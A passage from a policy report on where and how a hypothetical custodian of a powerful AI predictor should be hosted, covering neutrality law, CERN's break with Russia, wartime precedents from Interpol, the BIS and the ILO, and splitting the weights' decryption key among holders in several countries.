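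The custodian could then require clearances for those ten people and hire the other 190 from anywhere under ordinary checks. It should ask its host to explain each refusal to a reviewer whom both sides trust. To make it harder for one state to place both spies, the custodian could require each pair to include one engineer screened by Canada and one by Germany, and could split the decryption keys between the two groups. But both countries belong to NATO, so this would reassure Beijing less than it would Washington.

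## Deciding what neutrality will mean in practice

A custodian with users in Shanghai and Boston has to persuade each group that it is not working for the other's government. It can look for a host country that stays out of wars and adopt rules that treat every country alike. A neutral host helps less than its reputation suggests, because the international law of neutrality is old and deals mostly with armies.

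### What a neutral state must do

The Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907, ICRC text) sets the rules for neutrality in land war. Warring states may not move troops or supplies across a neutral country, recruit soldiers there, or set up radio stations there to communicate with their forces. The neutral state must prevent all of this on its territory. In return, the warring states must leave that territory alone, though Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914.

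The treaty requires much less on trade. A neutral state need not stop exports of weapons, or of "anything which can be of use to an army", to either side. It also need not stop either side from using its telegraph and telephone cables. If it does restrict these exports or the use of its cables, it must do so equally for both sides. A companion treaty on naval war, however, forbids a neutral government itself to supply war material to a state at war.

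Neither treaty mentions economic sanctions, and the closest they come to data is the telegraph, so a lawyer would have to argue by analogy. If a private custodian in Geneva told a general how to strengthen tank armour, the answer would resemble a private export or a telegram. Switzerland would have no clear duty to block it, but if it did block it, it would also have to block answers to the enemy's generals. This would change if the Swiss government ran the predictor, because the state would then be the supplier. It might also change if the custodian gave an army its own server in Geneva for directing operations, because the server would look rather like one of the forbidden radio stations.

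A neutral host therefore has a reason to keep its distance from the custodian. Debuf describes two clauses that provide this distance in the Swiss agreement with the Red Cross committee. Switzerland guarantees the committee's independence and freedom of action, and it bears no international responsibility for what the committee does. A custodian should ask for both, since a government can more easily tolerate decisions it dislikes if other states cannot hold it responsible for them.

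### Switzerland and the sanctions on Russia

Because the 1907 treaties do not cover sanctions, Switzerland treats them as a matter of policy, and its policy has changed several times. When it joined the League of Nations in 1920, it accepted a duty to take part in economic sanctions but not military ones. In 1938 it gave up that duty and returned to a stricter neutrality.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the Swiss government at first said only that it would stop people from using Switzerland to evade EU sanctions. Four days later it adopted the sanctions itself. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* attributes the change partly to international pressure. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026) confirms that the country "largely adopted" the EU's measures.

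The government handled weapons differently. When Germany asked in 2022 to pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine, Switzerland refused because it would not arm either side. It therefore treated Russia and Ukraine equally on ammunition, but not on banking and much other trade. A custodian in Geneva could not be sure which treatment its answers would get, since a ranking of heat-resistant alloys isn't ammunition but might be more useful to an air force.

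Russia put Switzerland on its list of "unfriendly" states in March 2022. That August it turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) quotes Russia's mission in Geneva as saying that neutrality "implies not joining the sanctions policy".

The campaign group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party launched a popular initiative to write stricter neutrality into Switzerland's constitution. It would have barred the country from imposing sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures against sanctions evasion. It would also have ruled out cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. On September 27, 2026, every canton and 70.1% of voters rejected it, according to Le News'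 *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said that Switzerland could keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

The vote means that Swiss neutrality will not guarantee a custodian's right to serve both sides in a war. If Switzerland adopted sanctions that covered technical services, a custodian in Geneva might have to cut off a whole country's universities within days. It should therefore ask for a host agreement that exempts civilian science from such sanctions.

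Russia's opinion of Switzerland may not matter much to a custodian whose main concern is China and the United States. Switzerland has been more cautious about China, and did not follow the EU, the United States and Canada when they sanctioned Chinese officials in March 2021 over abuses in Xinjiang. American and Chinese negotiators chose Geneva for trade talks in May 2025, so both governments apparently still found Switzerland acceptable.

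### What a NATO member can host

Canada is not neutral, but Montréal has hosted the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, since the 1940s, and Russia and China are both members. When Canada closed its airspace to Russian aircraft in February 2022, Russia stayed in the agency. It lost its seat on the governing council that October because too few member states voted for it. A NATO country can evidently host a body that serves its rivals when a treaty gives them the right to take part, but the invented custodian's Chinese users have no such right.

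The institution's Chinese staff might worry more about arrest. In December 2018 Canadian police detained Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, because the United States wanted her extradited on fraud charges. China detained two Canadians days later, and none of the three went home until September 2021. A neutral host might also have arrested her, because neutrality concerns war, not extradition. Switzerland is neutral, but in May 2015 its police arrested seven football officials at the request of the United States in Zurich, where FIFA is based.

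A host country's neutrality would matter most in a war that the country would otherwise join. Canada and Germany have promised to treat an attack on any NATO member as an attack on all of them. If they joined a war against Russia, the Canadian cabinet could use its wartime powers over the custodian, and Russia might regard the machines in Montréal as part of the enemy's war effort. Switzerland has kept out of foreign wars since 1815, which is an advantage, though it applies to a kind of war that has not happened since NATO was founded.

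### How the Red Cross committee practises neutrality

The International Committee of the Red Cross has practised institutional neutrality for longer than almost anyone. When its delegates find that guards are beating prisoners, they raise it privately with the authorities and usually tell nobody else. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that this keeps the findings out of politics and makes governments more willing to let delegates in. In some places the committee is the only organization the authorities accept.

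The committee also refuses to testify in court. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed that it could refuse, and the International Criminal Court later wrote a similar protection into its rules.

Delegates set the same conditions for prison visits with every government: they ask to see all the prisoners, to talk to them without guards listening, and to come back. A government that wants the visits for publicity but won't allow private conversations should get the same answer whether it invaded or was invaded.

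People have severely criticized the International Committee of the Red Cross for its silence during the Holocaust. In October 1942, when its members knew that Germany was deporting and murdering Jews, they met to consider a public appeal about the treatment of civilians. The draft did not even name Germany. Most members had favoured the appeal, but they dropped it after one of them, Philipp Etter, spoke against it. Etter was also president of Switzerland that year and had reason to fear a German invasion. The committee has since called its conduct then a failure. According to Debuf, its code of conduct now bars members from high public office in Switzerland and from working for organizations that favour one side in a war.

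Later cases are harder to judge. In 2003 the committee's delegates told American officers in private about the abuse of prisoners in Iraq, including at Abu Ghraib. The public learned of it from photographs in April 2004, and the committee's report leaked the next month. An earlier public statement might have spared some of those prisoners, but the committee might then have lost access to others in American custody.

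Raab-Gray and Marelli reply that confidentiality is "a means to an end" and does not amount to silence, because the committee takes its evidence to the people who can stop the abuse. The committee also reserves the right to speak publicly, but only if the violations are serious and repeated, the evidence is reliable, private talks have failed, and publicity is in the victims' interest.

A custodian has good reason to copy the committee's equal conditions, but less reason to copy its silence. The committee keeps quiet so that its delegates can reach prisoners, and the custodian needs no such access. If the custodian found evidence in its logs that a laboratory was building a weapon, keeping quiet would mainly protect the laboratory. The custodian could tell all its users in advance that it will report such evidence to a named body, which could be the OPCW for chemical weapons. Biological weapons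 have no equivalent inspectorate, so the custodian might have to report to the UN Secretary-General.

### CERN's break with Russia

For CERN, neutrality instead meant working with scientists from any country and staying out of military research. Russia was never a member, but it was an observer and helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). They worked under a cooperation agreement that renewed every five years unless one side gave six months' notice.

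CERN's Council ended this cooperation in stages. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) lists the early stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 8, 2022 | The Council condemns the invasion, suspends Russia's observer status and bars new collaborations |
| March 25, 2022 | It stops joint events and new appointments from Russian institutes |
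| June 16, 2022 | It declares that it intends to end the agreement when it expires |
| Spring 2023 | The experiments decide to leave Russian institutes' names off their papers |
| December 15, 2023 | The Council votes to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus |
| June 27, 2024 | Cooperation with Belarus ends |
| November 30, 2024 | Cooperation with Russia ends |

The Geneva Observer reports that the number of Russian and Belarusian scientists still working with CERN fell from about 850 in August 2023 to about 500 by that December. CERN's managers had warned the Council that 55 of them were "mission critical" for running the collider. In September 2024 CERN again put the number affected at about 500, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024).

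The ban applied to institutions, and CERN (2023) said it would continue to work with Russians affiliated elsewhere. According to Physics Today, about 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Others based at CERN risked losing their visas as well as their posts. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in Russian contributions to the experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs.

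The Council made one exception, for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, which has 16 member countries and a separate agreement with CERN. In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted to end that agreement, short of the required two-thirds, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), an article by the Russian science outlet T-invariant. Hungary was the only country that clearly opposed ending it, and many others abstained, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. CERN justified the exception by saying that the institute, like CERN, is an international body.

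The exception is narrow. Only Dubna scientists who were already involved with CERN can take part, and they can continue existing work but not start new joint projects. Russia has narrowed it further. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's largest nuclear research centre, forbade his staff to join Dubna as a way back into CERN.

### The arguments over the break

Supporters of the break pointed out that many Russian institutes had publicly endorsed the war. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian-born physicist at CERN, told Physics Today that the Dubna institute works with at least 78 Russian institutes sanctioned for trying to obtain supplies for the military. Russia provides nearly 80% of Dubna's budget and 93% of its staff, so Dubna is less international than CERN in practice. Ukraine's delegate to the Council, Borys Grynyov, called the Dubna agreement a "backdoor" for Russian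 spies.

Opponents said the break punished the wrong people. Hundreds of Russian physicists had signed a letter against the invasion, and some who had spoken out could not safely go home. Others might go home and end up in military research. Opponents also objected to the precedent. CERN had cut off a country only once before, in 1992, when it suspended cooperation with Yugoslavia after a UN Security Council resolution. It had not done so when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan or when the United States invaded Iraq. The Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who opposed the break, asked whether countries such as China would still trust organizations like CERN.

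Moscow publicly criticized the decision (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*), but Kovalchuk called the return of Russian specialists a "gift". He may have been making the best of a defeat, but his remark supports the opponents' claim that the break hurt Russian scientists more than their government. The charge of inconsistency is also strong. When CERN's Council acted against Yugoslavia, it had a Security Council resolution to follow. It had none against Russia, though the UN General Assembly had deplored the invasion, and it never published a test that it would apply to future invasions.

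The supporters' best argument is stronger for a custodian than for CERN. CERN publishes its results, so Russian weapons designers could read most of them anyway. A custodian's answers are private, so a laboratory that passed them to an army would give the army something it could not get elsewhere. But cutting off a whole country would also do more damage, because a hospital that lost access could not read the answers in a journal.

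### Who ended CERN's openness

The British think tank Chatham House presents CERN's one vote per member as protection against the actions of individual states, and gives the suspension of Russia as an example. But the suspension also shows that members can together close an institution to a country, whatever its host prefers. In a secret ballot in December 2023, 17 members voted to end cooperation with Russia and six abstained, according to The Geneva Observer. Switzerland, where CERN has its seat, abstained, while France, the other host, voted with the majority. Having its seat in a neutral country did not keep CERN neutral, because its members were mostly European governments that had already cut their own scientific ties with Russia.

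Full membership seems to protect a country from exclusion better than a cooperation agreement does. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports that Russia still takes part in ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, despite EU sanctions. Russia is a founding member and supplies parts of the machine. If a custodian wanted to keep Chinese users through a crisis, it could make China a voting member or rely on something China contributes. Either would make it harder for other members to exclude China, but would also give China more power over the custodian.

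### Rules on money and votes

Neutrality rules are most useful if the custodian adopts them before it knows which country they will hurt. An obvious rule would limit any state's share of the budget to, say, a quarter. LawZero would exceed this limit. Canada and Germany have offered it up to C$150 million each, and donors have given roughly C$50 million, so each government would provide about 43% of the total if it paid the full amount. To bring both shares down to a quarter, LawZero would have to raise another C$250 million elsewhere or turn down C$250 million from the two governments.

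No young institution would do that, and it might be unwise to ask. The custodian could let each state provide up to half at the start and lower the limit to a quarter over ten years. A limit for each state also doesn't account for alliances, and Canada and Germany, which are allies, together provide 86%. A limit doesn't prevent a shortage either. The United Nations caps any member's share of its regular budget at 22%, but late American payments have repeatedly left it short of cash.

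A more useful measure may be how long the custodian could last without its largest funder. The hypothetical custodian spends C$4 million a month and has C$36 million in reserve. If Canada paid 43% of its costs and then stopped, the reserve would cover the gap for about 21 months, which might be long enough to find another funder.

A custodian in Montréal could not copy the Red Cross committee's all-Swiss board. A board of 12 could instead have no more than three members from any one state and six from any one alliance. It should also exclude serving officials, as the committee now does. A mixed board would not guarantee independence, because a member who lives in Shanghai or Washington may face pressure at home.

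The custodian should make it hard to exclude a country. CERN's rules required 16 of 23 votes to end the agreement with Russia, and 17 governments voted to do so. A three-quarters rule would have required 18, so the same votes would have let the cooperation continue. CERN's agreement with Dubna renewed automatically, so it continued even though a majority voted to end it. It would have lapsed if the Council had needed to approve a renewal. A custodian's user agreements should therefore renew automatically, and excluding all of a country's users should require three-quarters of the board.

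This would sometimes keep the custodian open to a government's scientists even when most of the world considered that government an aggressor. That is easier to defend if the custodian can still act quickly against particular laboratories. An outside panel could suspend a laboratory of any nationality on evidence of weapons work, without a vote on the country.

### Military requests, reasons and wartime

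Under its founding convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". A custodian could adopt the same rule and refuse all armed forces, weapons laboratories and their contractors. It would have to refuse the Canadian army as readily as the Chinese one, and might lose money and goodwill in Ottawa as a result. The rule would also exclude harmless work, such as treatments for wounded soldiers. The custodian could allow medical requests from any army if it published the answers.

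A ban on all military users would affect some countries more than others. The United States has powerful AI systems of its own and would lose little, while a small country under attack might have no alternative. The ban would also fail to stop an army that makes its requests through a civilian university. The custodian should therefore ask users to state the purpose of sensitive requests and judge the likely use as well as the user.

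Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the custodian follows its own rules. CERN does not disclose how its members vote, so the public learned the result of the Russia ballot from anonymous sources. A custodian could publish the board's votes on access, along with how many requests it refuses from each country and why, without revealing what users asked. If it refused 4% of Chinese requests and 1% of Canadian ones, the gap might be due to bias or to differences in the subjects of the requests. An auditor could find out by resubmitting 200 borderline requests with only the user's country changed and counting how many decisions changed.

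When a war begins, the custodian should keep its existing civilian users on both sides and apply the same extra checks to both. Board members from the warring countries should not vote on access for either country. The custodian should also avoid statements about who is to blame. If it condemned one invasion, it would have to decide whether to condemn the next, perhaps one by a country that hosts or funds it. CERN's Council condemned Russia within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, and many of its staff would have been ashamed of anything less, but CERN was acting for its member governments, which had already taken a side.

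### Two enemies and one vaccine

These rules can still conflict. Suppose countries A and B are at war when a dangerous new virus starts to spread in both. Each health ministry asks the custodian for a vaccine design. The ban on military requests doesn't apply, but the design could help either country use the virus as a weapon, because an army that had vaccinated its soldiers could release the virus at less risk to itself. The predictor's reasoning might be even more dangerous if it revealed how the virus could change to escape the vaccine.

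The guardrail estimates how much an answer raises the odds of harm, and the estimate may depend on who is asking. Suppose A and B are at war, both ask for a vaccine, and the custodian has set the threshold at 3 on the guardrail's logarithmic scale. B has never had a biological weapons programme, and an answer would raise the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an increase of 2.3 on that scale. A once had such a programme, and an answer would raise the chance to 3 in 1,000, an increase of 3.4. B would get its vaccine and A would get "no prediction". Both estimates might be accurate, but the custodian would have helped one side in the war and left the other side's patients to die.

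The institution could apply the higher estimate to both requests and refuse both. This would treat A and B equally, but B's patients would suffer because of A's history. If one of B's allies had an equally good predictor, B would get its vaccine anyway and only A would go without.

A better approach is to assess the design separately from the reasoning behind it. Suppose the design alone scores 1.5 for B and 2.4 for A, both under the threshold. The custodian could then withhold the reasoning and publish the design to everyone at once, so that neither side got it first and other countries could use it too. A host's sanctions might not prevent this. The EU's export bans on Russia, for example, allow exceptions for medical purposes.

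If even the design scored too high for A, the custodian could send it to manufacturers in other countries, which would supply finished doses to both health ministries. If A wanted the design, this would only delay it, because A could work the design out from the doses. In 2021, researchers at Stanford University worked out the genetic sequences of two COVID-19 vaccines from drops left in used vials. A could also give the doses to its soldiers first. The delay would probably still be worthwhile, and the doses would save lives on both sides.

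The custodian should refuse A alone only if the outside panel found evidence that A was preparing to use the virus as a weapon. A would call this siding with its enemy. The custodian could answer that it had published the rule before the war, and that B would have lost its access on the same evidence.

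## Dividing the institution among countries and preparing to move

A custodian can follow its neutrality rules only while its host allows it to, and hosts change. If a good host has a 1% chance each year of turning bad, through an invasion, a coup or an election, the chance over 50 years is about 40%, and CERN has already lasted more than 70. Between 1938 and 1940, the seats of three international bodies, in Vienna, Basel and Geneva, quickly went from safe to dangerous.

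### The police commission in Vienna

The International Criminal Police Commission, now called Interpol, began in Vienna in 1923 to help national police forces share information. In 1937 its members agreed that the head of the Vienna police would be its president until 1942.

German troops entered Austria on March 12, 1938. *The Logic of Nazification* (Deflem, 2002) reports that at noon that day the commission's president, Michael Skubl, learned that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the German police, demanded his resignation. Skubl spent the next seven years in prison. The Nazis approved Otto Steinhäusl, a loyal Nazi, as head of the Vienna police, and the 1937 rule made him president of the commission too, so they did not need the members' votes to replace Skubl.

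When Steinhäusl died in June 1940, the commission's leaders proposed Reinhard Heydrich, the chief of the German Security Police, to replace him. Only 15 states agreed, fewer than the required two-thirds. The leaders got around this by leaving out the countries they could not reach and counting abstentions as consent. Heydrich then announced that his candidacy had "passed unanimously" and that the headquarters would be in Berlin.

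The Nazis gained the commission's files, including a registry of Roma and Sinti that became a basis for deporting them to concentration camps, according to Nationalfonds' *100 years of Interpol 1923–2023*. Deflem argues that the Nazis gained little from the commission beyond an illusion that international police cooperation was continuing, which may be true of the cooperation but does not account for the files. A custodian's query logs could likewise outlast the people who promised to protect them.

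Outsiders were slow to react. The FBI formally joined the commission three months after Germany annexed Austria. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, still called the commission an "independent entity" in 1939, and the FBI broke off contact only in December 1941. A captured custodian would also still have its name and web address, so scientists might keep sending it questions for months. To prevent this, the users' software could check for a digital certificate that people outside the host country can revoke. The custodian's rules should also never automatically give one of its posts to an official of the host country.

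### The Czechoslovak gold

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel helped Germany take another country's gold, even though nobody had captured the bank. Czechoslovakia's central bank kept some of its gold in a BIS account at the Bank of England in London. German troops occupied Prague on March 15, 1939. Three days later, two senior officials of the Czechoslovak bank signed an order to transfer the gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* (Michálek, 2017) gives the amount as 23,087 kilograms.

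The BIS passed the order on. On March 21 the Bank of England moved about £5.6 million in gold from one numbered BIS account to another, although its staff were fairly sure the first was Czechoslovak and believed the second was German. By the end of the month, the Reichsbank had sent most of the gold to the Belgian and Dutch central banks and sold the rest in London.

In its own history, the BIS writes that the officials gave the order under duress, "as it later transpired". One of them, Josef Malík, confirmed this in a letter to the BIS that October, after escaping to Paris. But the BIS had reason to suspect the order from the start, because it came from a capital that a foreign army had occupied three days earlier. The governor of the Bank of France was suspicious at the time and, according to the Bank of England's wartime history, proposed asking the BIS to transfer no Czechoslovak assets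 until its board next met. Montagu Norman, the Bank of England's governor, declined because he thought it dangerous for board members to put political pressure on the BIS's president. When Norman told his colleagues about the proposal on March 22, most of the gold had already moved.

The BIS's legal protections made the transfer harder to stop. Britain had promised by treaty not to interfere with the bank, and the government's lawyers concluded that the government could not prevent the Bank of England from obeying the transfer order. Immunity restricts friendly governments as well as hostile ones, even when a friendly government is trying to stop a theft. Once Britain was at war, it decided that the full immunities no longer bound it and required the Bank of England to get Treasury approval for BIS orders. Czechoslovakia did not get its share of the recovered gold until 1982.

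Britain acted faster in 1940, when the Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states. By that August it had prohibited transfers of their assets, including gold, according to Hansard (1940), the record of the British parliament. The Bank of Lithuania recalls that nearly all countries refused Soviet requests for Lithuania's gold. But in the 1960s Britain used the Lithuanian gold it held to settle claims with the Soviet Union, and returned the full amount only after Lithuania regained independence. So a foreign state may keep an asset safe from an invader and then use it for its own purposes.

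### The Labour Office's move to Montréal

The International Labour Office, the secretariat of the International Labour Organization (ILO), left Geneva in time. It had been planning for an emergency move since Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and by February 1939 it had a committee working on emergency measures. That April, the Nelson Evening Mail's *International Labour Office* (1939) reported that Switzerland had told the office to leave within 24 hours if war broke out, for fear that its presence would compromise Swiss neutrality. The office nevertheless stayed in Geneva for the first months of the war. Mayer's *The ILO during World War II* describes a Swiss government torn between keeping the organization and expelling it, which suggests that a neutral host may become less welcoming when its neutrality starts to matter.

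The office first chose Vichy, in central France, as its refuge. It leased a hotel there for 50 officials and sent its archives early in 1940. A few months later France surrendered, and Marshal Pétain's collaborationist government moved to Vichy. The office's American director, John Winant, then asked the United States to take the office, but it refused because it did not want to appear to take sides. London was too exposed to the war. Canada agreed, and McGill University in Montréal offered the office a disused chapel.

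Winant could not get consent from the chair of the workers' group, one of the three groups that govern the ILO, but he went ahead. He argued that he was only moving a temporary "working centre" and that the office itself remained in Geneva. About 40 officials of 18 nationalities, roughly 8% of the earlier staff, left for Montréal. The Vichy government forbade its citizens to go to a country at war with Germany, so the French officials had to stay in the United States, at least for a time. Canada did not settle the office's immunities until August 1941. The office grew to 143 staff by 1944 and returned to Geneva in 1948.

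A custodian could copy Winant's legal device by writing into its statutes that its work may move without its legal seat. It should also choose two refuges far apart, because the same war might reach places as close together as Geneva and Vichy. It could sign a host agreement with each refuge's government in advance, to take effect on the day its staff arrived.

### Splitting the key

A custodian can also reduce its dependence on its host before any trouble starts by keeping its headquarters, staff, backups and keys in different states. The invented custodian has begun by storing its backup in Berlin, much as Estonia keeps copies of its databases in Luxembourg. If the backup is encrypted, the German police could seize the drive without getting the weights. They would still need the key, which is short enough to write on a postcard. If one person held it, the police would need to pressure only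 that person.

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it but k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. If the key is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it, the custodian picks a random parabola with height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + x². The custodian then gives each holder one of the heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one parabola of this form passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out the curve and read off the 7. Two holders cannot, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both of their points. Real systems use much larger numbers, and they use modular ("clock") arithmetic so that two holders can't even narrow the key down.

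Suppose that the holders live in five states, and that each state has a 10% chance of coercing its holder over some period, independently of the others. The chance that at least three give in is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

This is less than 1%, compared with 10% for a single holder. But states do not always act independently. They might agree that the custodian had become too dangerous, or the United States might threaten all five with sanctions at once. If there is also a 5% chance that all five act together, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856, or about 5.8%. That is almost seven times the risk when the states act independently, and most of it comes from joint action.

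The same rule can also lock out the custodian, because holders can die, lose their shares, or receive court orders forbidding them to help. The table shows the risks for every possible threshold, assuming each of the five holders has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the custodian needs the key.

| Holders needed, out of five | States get the key, acting separately | States get the key, with a 5% chance that all act together | Custodian is locked out |
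|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

Requiring four holders instead of three does little to protect against states acting together, and it makes a lockout over nine times as likely. The choice of countries matters more. If only two of the five states are allies, and the 5% chance of joint action applies just to them, the risk under the three-holder rule falls from 5.8% to about 2.2%, because the allies still need a third share. A custodian should therefore place no more than two of its five shares within any one alliance.

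Even the experts who design such systems can lock themselves out. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. According to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee lost his key and the association had to annul the vote. heise online's *WTF* reports that the association held a new election and decided that two of the three keys would be enough in future. A custodian that lost its running copy and could not decrypt its backup would have to train the predictor again, possibly without the necessary machines or staff. The custodian should make the key holders rebuild a test key every year.

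### Where the running model is exposed

Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are stored. The machines in Montréal must hold the weights in usable form to answer questions, so an official who controlled those machines might copy the weights without asking any of the five holders.

The custodian can make this harder by keeping the decrypted weights only in the machines' working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Restarting the model would then require three holders. Police who unplugged the servers and carried them away would get nothing, but police with better technical advice would leave them running. After every power cut, the custodian would also have to reach three people in three countries before it could serve anyone.

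The custodian could also divide the running model. Engineers already spread large models over many chips, so it might run the first half of the predictor in Montréal and the second half in Berlin. Neither country would have the whole model on its territory. A signal takes at least 60 milliseconds to travel between the two cities and back, so if the predictor wrote out its reasoning in 1,000 steps, each waiting for the one before, the answer would take at least an extra minute. Chemists could accept that delay. But either country could stop the whole service by switching off its half.

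### What each added country costs

Every new site gives another state some power over the custodian. If the custodian kept unencrypted backups in five countries, each with a 10% chance of seizing its copy, the chance of losing at least one would be 41% (see the table's first row). An office creates more ties than a backup because it comes with staff and often a local grant, as LawZero's planned Berlin office does.

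A key share creates hardly any such ties. It can sit in a safe at a university or a notary's office, and a state that seizes one share learns nothing from it. It therefore makes sense to spread the key over five countries and the encrypted backups over two or three, and to run the model in as few as possible. The custodian shouldn't spread its query logs at all, since it can protect old ones better by deleting them.

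These arrangements also fail if the headquarters can recall everything. A Canadian court could order the directors in Montréal to bring back the backup from Berlin and collect the shares. The backup and the shares should therefore belong to a foundation in another country whose board the directors cannot instruct. The custodian would then have to trust that board, which could refuse to return the weights in a dispute or even use them to set up a rival custodian.

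### When to leave and who decides

The police commission's president lost his post on the day of the invasion, but the ILO had about two years between its first emergency plans and the fall of France. A custodian cannot know how much warning it will have, so it needs one set of triggers for preparing to move and another for moving.

The custodian should start preparing to move if the host gives notice to end the host agreement, proposes a law that would remove court review, or refuses visas to engineers the custodian cannot replace, or if there is a war in a neighboring country. It should move if officials enter the machine room without permission, the host detains a director or tries to appoint one, the cabinet orders the custodian to run or withhold the model, or foreign troops occupy the city. By then, staff in the host country may be unable to act, so people elsewhere must be able to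 carry out the plan without them.

An institution can tolerate false alarms if the first steps of a move are cheap and reversible. In May 1940 the BIS left Basel, which is on the German border, for a hotel in the Swiss mountains. Germany did not invade, and the bank returned that October.

The decision to move should not depend on one person. Winant saved the ILO by acting without everyone's consent, but the head of the League of Nations, Joseph Avenol, at first turned down an offer of refuge from Princeton University. Mayer attributes this to Avenol's sympathy for Germany and its allies. The custodian could let any three of its five key holders declare an emergency, which would work even if the director were imprisoned or disloyal. But three holders who favoured one government could invent an emergency and take the weights to its country. The plan should therefore name the possible destinations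 in advance and let the holders choose only among those.

### Orders given under duress

The signatures on the Czechoslovak order were genuine, so a better check on identity would not have saved the gold. The BIS needed a rule for orders that came from the right people in the wrong circumstances. A custodian's rule might read:

> If foreign troops or host-state officials control the headquarters or have detained a director, nobody outside the host country shall obey an instruction sent from there to copy, move or unlock the weights. This ban lasts until the person who gave the instruction has met three key holders in another country and satisfied them that he or she is acting freely.

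Under such a rule, the gold would have stayed in its account at least until Malík reached Paris. The custodian might be unable to use its backup for months, but that would be much less harmful than losing control of the weights.

The custodian should publish the rule, because officials who know that a director's order will have no effect abroad have less to gain by arresting the director. Some shops similarly put up a sign saying that the staff cannot open the safe, which gives robbers less reason to threaten them.

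A custodian could misuse this rule to escape an elected government's legitimate orders. The rule should therefore cover only the weights, so that police with a warrant can still get one suspect's records. The rule doesn't give the staff in Montréal any right to disobey Canadian law. It works because the key holders in other countries are not subject to that law, though a Canadian judge might still punish the directors for setting up the arrangement.

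### What moves first

It is safest for a custodian to move before it has to. From October 1938 to June 1940, the BIS shipped about 130 tonnes of gold to New York for European central banks, according to its *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997). Such shipments quickly dwindled after that. A custodian should likewise send its encrypted backup abroad in a quiet year, when its host is likely to grant any export permit it needs.

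| What moves | Preparation | Time after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deputies outside the host country, with written powers | Hours |
| Users' connections | A certificate that the key holders can revoke | Hours |
| Weights | An encrypted backup already at the refuge | Days, to gather three shares |
| Money | Accounts in a second country | Days |
| Staff | Visas and host agreements signed in advance | Weeks |
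| Machines | Spare capacity at the refuge | Months or years |

Authority has to move first because nobody can lawfully use the money or the backup without it. The table omits the logs because deleting them in a crisis might destroy evidence that a court had already demanded. The custodian should instead rely on its normal deletion schedule. The staff list should include deputies of several nationalities for each essential job, since some governments may forbid their citizens to go, as the Vichy government did.

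RISC-V's foundation moved to Switzerland in about four months, but it owned little besides a published standard. The hypothetical custodian's 2,000 processors would fill about 250 servers weighing some 30 tonnes, which one large cargo plane could carry. It would be harder to find a building in the new country with enough cooling and about three megawatts of electricity, enough for a few thousand homes. A site for training new models might need a hundred times as much power, and in many countries a new grid connection of that size takes years. The chips might also need a new American export licence, and a host that had just tried to seize the model would be unlikely to let the hardware leave.

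The custodian should therefore plan to abandon its main machines. It needs only 1,600 processors to serve its users, so it could keep the other 400 at the refuge from the start. With those, it could provide a quarter of its normal service within days of a move. It should leave them switched off until it moves, because once they are running the model, the second host can seize the weights too.

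## Comparing Canada, Switzerland, a treaty organization and a great power

A custodian that has planned how to leave its host country still has to decide where to start. Founders often skip this decision. LawZero, for example, started in Montréal, where Bengio already worked. Institutions that belong to many governments more often have countries compete to host them, and two past contests suggest what a custodian could expect.

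### How CERN and the Green Climate Fund chose their hosts

Around 1950, the planners of what became CERN listed criteria for its site that seemed "tailor-made for Geneva", according to Nikhef (2024), the Dutch institute for particle physics. Niels Bohr, a senior figure in European physics, wanted the laboratory in Copenhagen anyway. France then offered Longjumeau, near Paris, and the Netherlands offered the area around Arnhem, which the war had wrecked. In October 1952, delegates met in Amsterdam and argued over the four sites for four days.

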